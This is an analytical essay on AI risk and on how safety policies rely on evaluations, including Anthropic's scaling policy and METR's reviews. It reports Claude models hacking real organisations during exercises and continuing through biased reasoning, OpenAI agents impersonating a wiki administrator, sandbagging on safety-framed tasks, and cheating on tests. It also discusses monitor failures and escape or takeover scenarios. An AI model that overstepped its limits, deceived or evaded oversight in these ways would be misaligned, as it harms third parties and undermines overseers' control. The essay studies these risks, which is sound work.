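An attacker doesn't need a high success rate if attempts are cheap. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 networks would cost $168,000. If defenders stopped 99% of them, ten would still succeed. The AI also doesn't need abilities its user already has. A criminal who attacks a hospital knows which hospital to attack and how to demand a ransom, and may need help only with the hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies such cases as misuse, separate from malfunctions and from the effects of AI spreading through society.

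OpenAI's highest danger rating for hacking, "Critical", reflects the same reasoning. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. A model could meet either condition and still be useless at medicine, management and law. The institute said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold.

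One objection is that these models aren't narrow. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. That is probably right, but it doesn't support the reassuring argument. If the Astra models lack general intelligence, a system can plan and adapt well in a dangerous field without it. If their hacking skill shows that they are close to general intelligence, the argument no longer applies to them.

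A better objection is that breaking into one company isn't a catastrophe. Companies restore their systems from backups, and an attack on a whole country's infrastructure would meet a large and determined response. The test doesn't show that hacking alone could overcome these defenses, but it does show that what an AI can't do is a poor guide to how much damage it could help somebody do.

### Machines with too much authority

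The reassuring argument also overlooks the possibility that people might put a dangerous machine in charge instead of resisting it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that the real danger was "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He expected people to keep asking more of machines than their designers intended, and to trust the results when they shouldn't.

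Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* helps explain how a machine can perform impressively without understanding what it does. According to NHPR's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* (2017), Dennett credits Charles Darwin and Alan Turing with the same discovery, that competence doesn't require comprehension. People get into trouble when they see competence and assume comprehension.

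The Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy reached a similar conclusion in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He expected people impressed by a system's one strong skill to use it outside its range. For example, a medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it can't recognise.

Bundy thought mistakes like this threaten individuals but not humanity, except when a machine has the power to launch weapons of mass destruction. In 1983 the Reagan administration proposed a missile defence system in which satellites would detect a Soviet launch and lasers would destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. The system would have only seconds to respond, so no human could check the decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that started the war the system was supposed to prevent. A moonrise and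 a flock of geese had triggered earlier warning systems, but in those systems a person could call off the response.

Having a person check a system's alarms lowers the chance that a false one gets through. Suppose a system judges 1,000 ambiguous signals a year and is right 99.99% of the time. Over ten years, it has about a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If a person catches 99 of every 100 false alarms, the chance that one gets through falls to about 1%. In practice, the protection would be weaker, because people who watch reliable machines catch far fewer errors than that.

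The missile example is a counterexample to the claim that a catastrophe requires planning and adapting, because a stupid machine that controls weapons could cause one with a single mistake. Bundy's title claims more than his article supports, although he would presumably answer that whoever connected the machine to the missiles is at fault. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a system with limited abilities can matter a great deal if it is widely used or has a critical job.

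Bundy's description of AI is more dated than his warning. His examples could each do only one job, but today's language models can do many, so people are even more tempted to give them another job.

### Skilled but reckless

In 2026 several Claude models appear to have attacked real organisations by mistake. Anthropic was testing the models' hacking skills in exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described three incidents in which Claude got into other organisations' systems.

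In September Anthropic published a deeper assessment and disclosed a fourth incident. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning. The September assessment casts much more doubt on this explanation. Researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.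 When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Anthropic calls the two problems "biased reasoning", which means interpreting the evidence to justify continuing, and "recklessness". If Mythos 5 made a plain error because it couldn't tell a real network from a fake one, a more intelligent model should do better. But if its reasoning was biased towards any interpretation that let it finish the task, a more intelligent model might just produce more convincing justifications. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning to look for dangerous behaviour, would have missed the incident because it judged from that reasoning that the targets were simulated.

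Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most re-runs it kept going.

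In these cases, a weakness made the AI more dangerous. The AI needed its hacking skill to get in, but with better judgement it would have stopped. Subtracting an AI's weaknesses from its strengths would therefore give a misleading idea of the risk.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that an AI might try to take power. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other copies or tried to hide what they had done. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It also thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

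Newer models seem to behave better, but still not well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm real systems.

### Many narrow systems together

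*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a large set of AI services could together have general intelligence, even if each service does only a limited task. Suppose a company asks for a better battery. One service searches the literature, another proposes materials, a third simulates them and a fourth plans the laboratory tests. If no existing service can do one of the steps, a service that specialises in building AI develops one that can.

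That last step makes the collection general. At any moment it can't do some tasks, but it can keep adding the missing skills, much as a person learns them. At EA Global (2018), Drexler explained that the word "comprehensive" in his phrase "comprehensive AI services" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. AI research is also a set of tasks, so services that automate it could speed up progress without any single machine that rewrites itself.

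Bundy expected something similar, which he called a coalition of systems, but with people in charge of it. He was sceptical of simply sending each task to the right specialist, because human thinking combines several abilities at once. If one system succeeds at 95% of programming tasks and 20% of legal ones, and another has those rates reversed, a dispatcher that picks the right system 90% of the time would give the pair a success rate of 87.5% in both fields. But writing a program that calculates tax requires both kinds of knowledge together, so the dispatcher doesn't help much.

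This objection has weakened since 2017, because a language model can now coordinate the specialists with some understanding of what each one does. But the collection is still limited by its coordinator. If the coordinator misunderstands the assignment, the specialists will carry out the wrong plan, however good they are at their own tasks.

Drexler mostly considers AI services safer than a single powerful agent. People can give each service a limited task and limited information, and use some services to check others. But he also says the services could help malicious people, or make it easier for someone to build a dangerous general agent. Researchers also need to study how to prevent the whole collection from starting to behave like an agent with goals of its own.

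A collection of programs can also do damage without behaving like a single mind, and without any of them planning it. Bundy, for example, blames the "flash crash" of 2010 on fast, secretive trading programs competing with each other.

An AI that excels only at AI research could be a more direct route to general AI, though forecasters disagree about whether it would get there quickly. The danger is greatest if that AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to prevent this and that using a misaligned AI to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. Such an AI could pass its flaws on to systems better than it at everything else.

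It wouldn't need to earn money, win over the public or defend a data centre, because the company would already be supplying it with chips, electricity and staff. Its weaknesses outside research would therefore protect people much less than the reassuring argument implies. People could still refuse to use what it built, but only if they could tell something was wrong with it.

### When an AI would need broad ability

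The reassuring argument is strongest against the most dramatic scenario, in which an AI escapes human control and survives every attempt to regain it.

| Scenario | What the AI must do well | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal attacks a hospital's computers with AI | Hacking | The goal, the target and the plan for getting paid |
| An automated weapon responds to a false alarm | Nothing, since one mistake is enough | The weapon and the authority to fire it |
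| A company's research AI builds a flawed but more general successor | AI research | Chips, electricity and trust |
| An AI escapes and resists every attempt to shut it down | Hacking, deception, making money, running hardware and adapting to countermeasures | Very little, once they notice |

In the last scenario people stop cooperating, so the AI has to do nearly everything itself. Hacking into a data centre would not be enough, because somebody has to pay for electricity and replace broken parts. The AI Security Institute tracks some of the relevant skills separately from hacking, and the charts in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cover simplified AI research, simplified self-replication (in which an AI copies itself onto other computers), and basic skills that would come before more dangerous ones.

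The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes a similar view of which systems are most dangerous. His essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous all at once. This focus seems right for loss of control, but a law limited to such systems would not cover the first two scenarios in the table.

An AI's weaknesses also give people chances to notice what it is doing. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, and people have an independent 20% chance of noticing each one. The AI's chance of finishing unnoticed is then only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Even if it carried out nine steps brilliantly, it could still reveal itself by writing a suspicious email during the tenth.

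But people have to be looking. The fourth Claude incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an earlier search had missed it, even though Claude wasn't trying to hide. Anthropic has since improved its monitoring, and says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. Without such monitoring, the 20% in the example could easily be close to zero.

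Defenders also have time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before criminals can get open models that are as good at hacking. Anyone can download open models and run them without effective safeguards. These models used to trail the best closed models in hacking by six to ten months. The lag has fallen to between four and seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The AI Security Institute warns that this measurement doesn't predict whether open models will match the bigger jumps that closed models made later in 2026.

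The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer reasons for reassurance that don't depend on AI staying narrow. They expect advanced AI to spread slowly through society, and think people can limit the risk by keeping control of AI even if its goals aren't quite right. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both claims. Slow adoption is plausible for hospitals and courts, which have rules to follow and reputations to protect, but much less plausible for criminals, who don't need anyone's permission, or for AI companies, which can use a new model before anyone else has it.

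### If the gap closed quickly

People would lose much of this protection if AI's remaining weaknesses disappeared within a year or two. In the ten-step example, if better AI cut the chance of noticing each step from 20% to 5%, the chance of a takeover that nobody notices in time would rise from 11% to about 60%. Precautions that rely on a known weakness, such as an AI's inability to keep a deception going for weeks, could fail without anyone realising.

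A fast change would also leave less time to prepare. Testers would have to replace their tests more quickly, and the Zero Energy result suggests that this is already difficult. The AI Security Institute reported that in April 2026 the best model took over a much easier network in three out of ten attempts. By December two models had beaten the network that the institute's chief executive had expected "to hold for a lot longer".

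Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced models, followed by an international agreement between governments. They also warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself, so one company's caution might not be enough. In July 2026 six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

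Delay would also postpone medicines and other benefits. If the weaknesses were going to last for decades anyway, it would add little safety. How much delay is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how likely the weaknesses are to disappear quickly.

The researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gives about a 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), they agreed that their estimates weren't very far apart and that even a 20% chance is high enough that the world needs a serious plan.

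## What goes wrong when safety decisions rest on test scores?

AI companies decide how closely to guard a new model partly by testing whether it could do serious harm. Scores on these tests can be as misleading as exam scores, and both overestimating and underestimating the danger have serious consequences.

### How the policies work

In a typical safety policy, a company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests how close its models are to having it, and says what it will do if they gain it.

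Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon that might cause catastrophic damage. The safeguards for models that cross the threshold include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

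Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is voluntary, and some of its commitments have loosened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the older policy tied each level of ability to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause development. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

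Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases. One is when it is clearly ahead of everyone else with a model that can automate AI research, and it can't make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

### Acting too early or too late

Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability. A good test flags nine of them, but it also flags 18 of the 90 harmless models, perhaps because they had practised on similar questions. The table compares it with a test that uses poor prompts and one that has become too easy:

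| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 9 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 33% | 1.4% |
| Poorly prompted | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 36% | 5.8% |
| Too easy | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% | No model cleared |

Even the good test raises two false alarms for every real one. False alarms lead to tight security that slows staff down and filters that block harmless questions.

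Missing a danger could do far more harm. If a dangerous model would do 100 times as much damage as the precautions cost, and the precautions would prevent that damage, they are worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. The company should then take them even for models that pass the good test. If that is too expensive, the company needs better evidence than this test can provide.

Anthropic has changed its policy because of both errors. The first version, from 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. It also stopped committing to particular tests in advance, because they could miss new risks or lead to too much caution. Its staff now have to argue that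 a model is far enough from the threshold.

Anthropic may have learned from experience, or it may have relaxed a rule because following it would have been inconvenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to find a way around any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to be careful with an obviously risky model even if it technically hasn't crossed one. If he is right, the threshold matters less than the judgement of the people applying it. But companies set thresholds in advance because people's judgement may be poor when they are rushing to release a model.

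### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

The threshold for models that automate AI research is one of the hardest to apply. Anthropic worries about this ability because it could speed up AI progress so much that all the other dangers arrive very quickly.

A model can cross the threshold in two ways. One is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

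- AI is progressing, or Anthropic expects it to progress, at least twice as fast as it ever did for an extended period without much help from AI. The pace must also be double what Anthropic would expect without that help.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress will probably speed up even more.

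Doubling the pace here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and better methods each normally bring a threefold gain per year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would probably not be enough to double the pace, because progress also depends on other things.

Nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, so people have to estimate it. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold to settle one of the ambiguities. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't crossed if AI's help only keeps progress from slowing down, however large that help is. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

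### The staff survey

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, it argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model automating research was very low. Its tests were no longer hard enough to support this claim, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

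METR published its review in May and concluded that the survey was very weak evidence. It criticised the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

If one in ten employees thought a model could do their job, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. A bigger survey would fix that, but not the problem of staff misjudging the model. METR pointed to its earlier research on how badly people judge such things, including the trial in which developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

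METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's reasoning overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

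### Did Anthropic cross the threshold?

The possibility that METR raised in May soon became the main issue. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double, as Brinsa reports. It also wrote that it had become less confident that it hadn't reached the threshold, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic decided not to release an internal model called Model 2 but did not slow development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

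The private version of the report was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

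In November METR published its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same day, it published its estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

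Cotra compared this estimate with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The August report covered models up to 15 July, while METR's estimate was for October, so both could be right. The public data are also inconclusive. METR's estimate from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index was 1.9, with a wide margin of error. If we treat the estimate's confidence interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is about 40%.

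But Anthropic's policy requires only that the company "observe or expect" a doubling and that automation be a plausible cause. METR also based its estimate on private evidence that it found more informative than the index. If that estimate is roughly right, Cotra's reading is probably correct for October. For July, the evidence supports METR's weaker conclusion.

The clearest immediate effect of crossing the threshold is that outside review becomes compulsory for any Risk Report with redactions so significant that a reader of the public version couldn't properly judge its conclusions. Crossing it wouldn't automatically make Anthropic stop. Anthropic also determines whether its models have crossed the threshold, so it has a say in whether it must undergo outside review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review at any time. The Trust hadn't done so for the August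 report, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic gave METR access anyway.

### Why a score can be too low

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. It adds that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

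A model can score low because its testers haven't got the best out of it. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, rose from 63% to almost 100% when the model could keep its earlier reasoning. A similar underestimate on a hacking test would be dangerously reassuring, because criminals can spend months looking for a better setup. For this reason, in 2024 Anthropic began requiring its testers to match the effort they expect from attackers and to estimate how much later improvements could add to a model's performance.

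An easy test also hides differences between strong models. If one model gets 97% and another 99%, the second makes a third as many mistakes but scores only two points higher. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score only 99%.

A model's progress can also look very different depending on the test. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't polish its general skills. A company that looked only at the index could easily have missed the larger improvement.

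Models may also perform below their ability, which is called sandbagging when it is deliberate. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on matched coding tasks when the work was framed as safety research, compared with about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research.

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it checked for sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The review also found many cases of cheating, which would make scores too high. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could have made the results misleading. These checks are useful, but they depend on the model's reasoning being honest and the company's answers being accurate.

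In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as planning something without mentioning it in their reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests. A model that was good at hiding its abilities could also hide that skill during tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists these limitations: models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and they may recognise tests more often than it believes.

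### Trials in real work

Companies can rely less on test scores by collecting other kinds of evidence. Trials in real work reveal problems that tests leave out, such as vague instructions or code that nobody can maintain. A randomised trial can also measure how much a model helps people without relying on what they say about it.

Such trials are slow and expensive. An expert's attempt at one TasteVal problem cost over $9,000, and by the time a company has the results of a long trial, it may have replaced the model. The results can also be biased, as they were in METR's second developer trial, because many developers didn't want to work without AI. Researchers can't run realistic trials for the worst dangers, since they can't ask volunteers to build and release a biological weapon.

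Trials are also bad at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Outside assessors with inside access

Outside assessors can examine unreleased models and private data, and they have less reason than the company to reach a comforting conclusion. In its work on the August report, for example, METR pointed out that "less than two" left out how close the estimate was to two, which it could not have done without access to the private version.

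The work costs little by the standards of an AI company. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. For the company, the bigger drawback is probably the risk that its secrets leak.

The main weakness is that Anthropic's redactions leave readers to take much of the reasoning on trust, although METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. The redactions have a safety purpose as well as a commercial one, since the details could speed up other developers. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of what was hidden had several plausible interpretations.

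The terms of access also vary. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a reviewer who sees only the company's report can find bad arguments much more easily than missing facts.

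Risk assessments can be published without heavy redaction. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a METR assessment of the risk from AI agents inside their companies. Except where noted, the redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* removed nothing important to its conclusions. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for material it won't publish. If lawmakers kept the evidence secret, they could check it without exposing it to competitors.

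### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and Axios reports that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These included the cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations during hacking exercises.

The obvious drawback is that something has to go wrong first, and someone has to notice it. The first three cases Anthropic disclosed went back as far as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, but the company found them only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

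The company then has to tell people. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They created an account that looked like the administrator's by replacing one letter of its name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

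A company that searches its records carefully may report more incidents than one that doesn't look, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. Outsiders who punish companies for each report could discourage them from searching.

### Written arguments that a system is safe

A written safety argument, often called a safety case, sets out why a company believes its system won't cause a catastrophe. It can combine evidence from tests, trials and incidents, and critics can dispute a particular step. Anthropic had written its reasoning down, so METR could object that the company had ignored partial automation.

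Anthropic's August argument about misalignment has eight main claims. If all eight had to be true, and each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the argument would have only a 66% chance of holding. But some of the claims serve as backups for others. For example, if a model turned out to be misaligned, monitoring might still catch it before it did serious harm.

Backup arguments for safety help less when they share a weakness. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that if its models did have strong covert abilities, many of its other claims would fail too. Anthropic's argument also considers eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out these eight doesn't rule out dangers missing from the list.

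These documents take a lot of work to write and check. Mowshowitz says the August report is 186 pages long, and few outsiders will read all of it. The people who wrote it also work for a company that wants to keep developing its models, so they may accept weak evidence for a convenient conclusion.

AI could make safety cases less reliable. Once models can automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind these cases. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers whose models reach that point meet very high standards of evidence and consider whether those models have manipulated the evidence.
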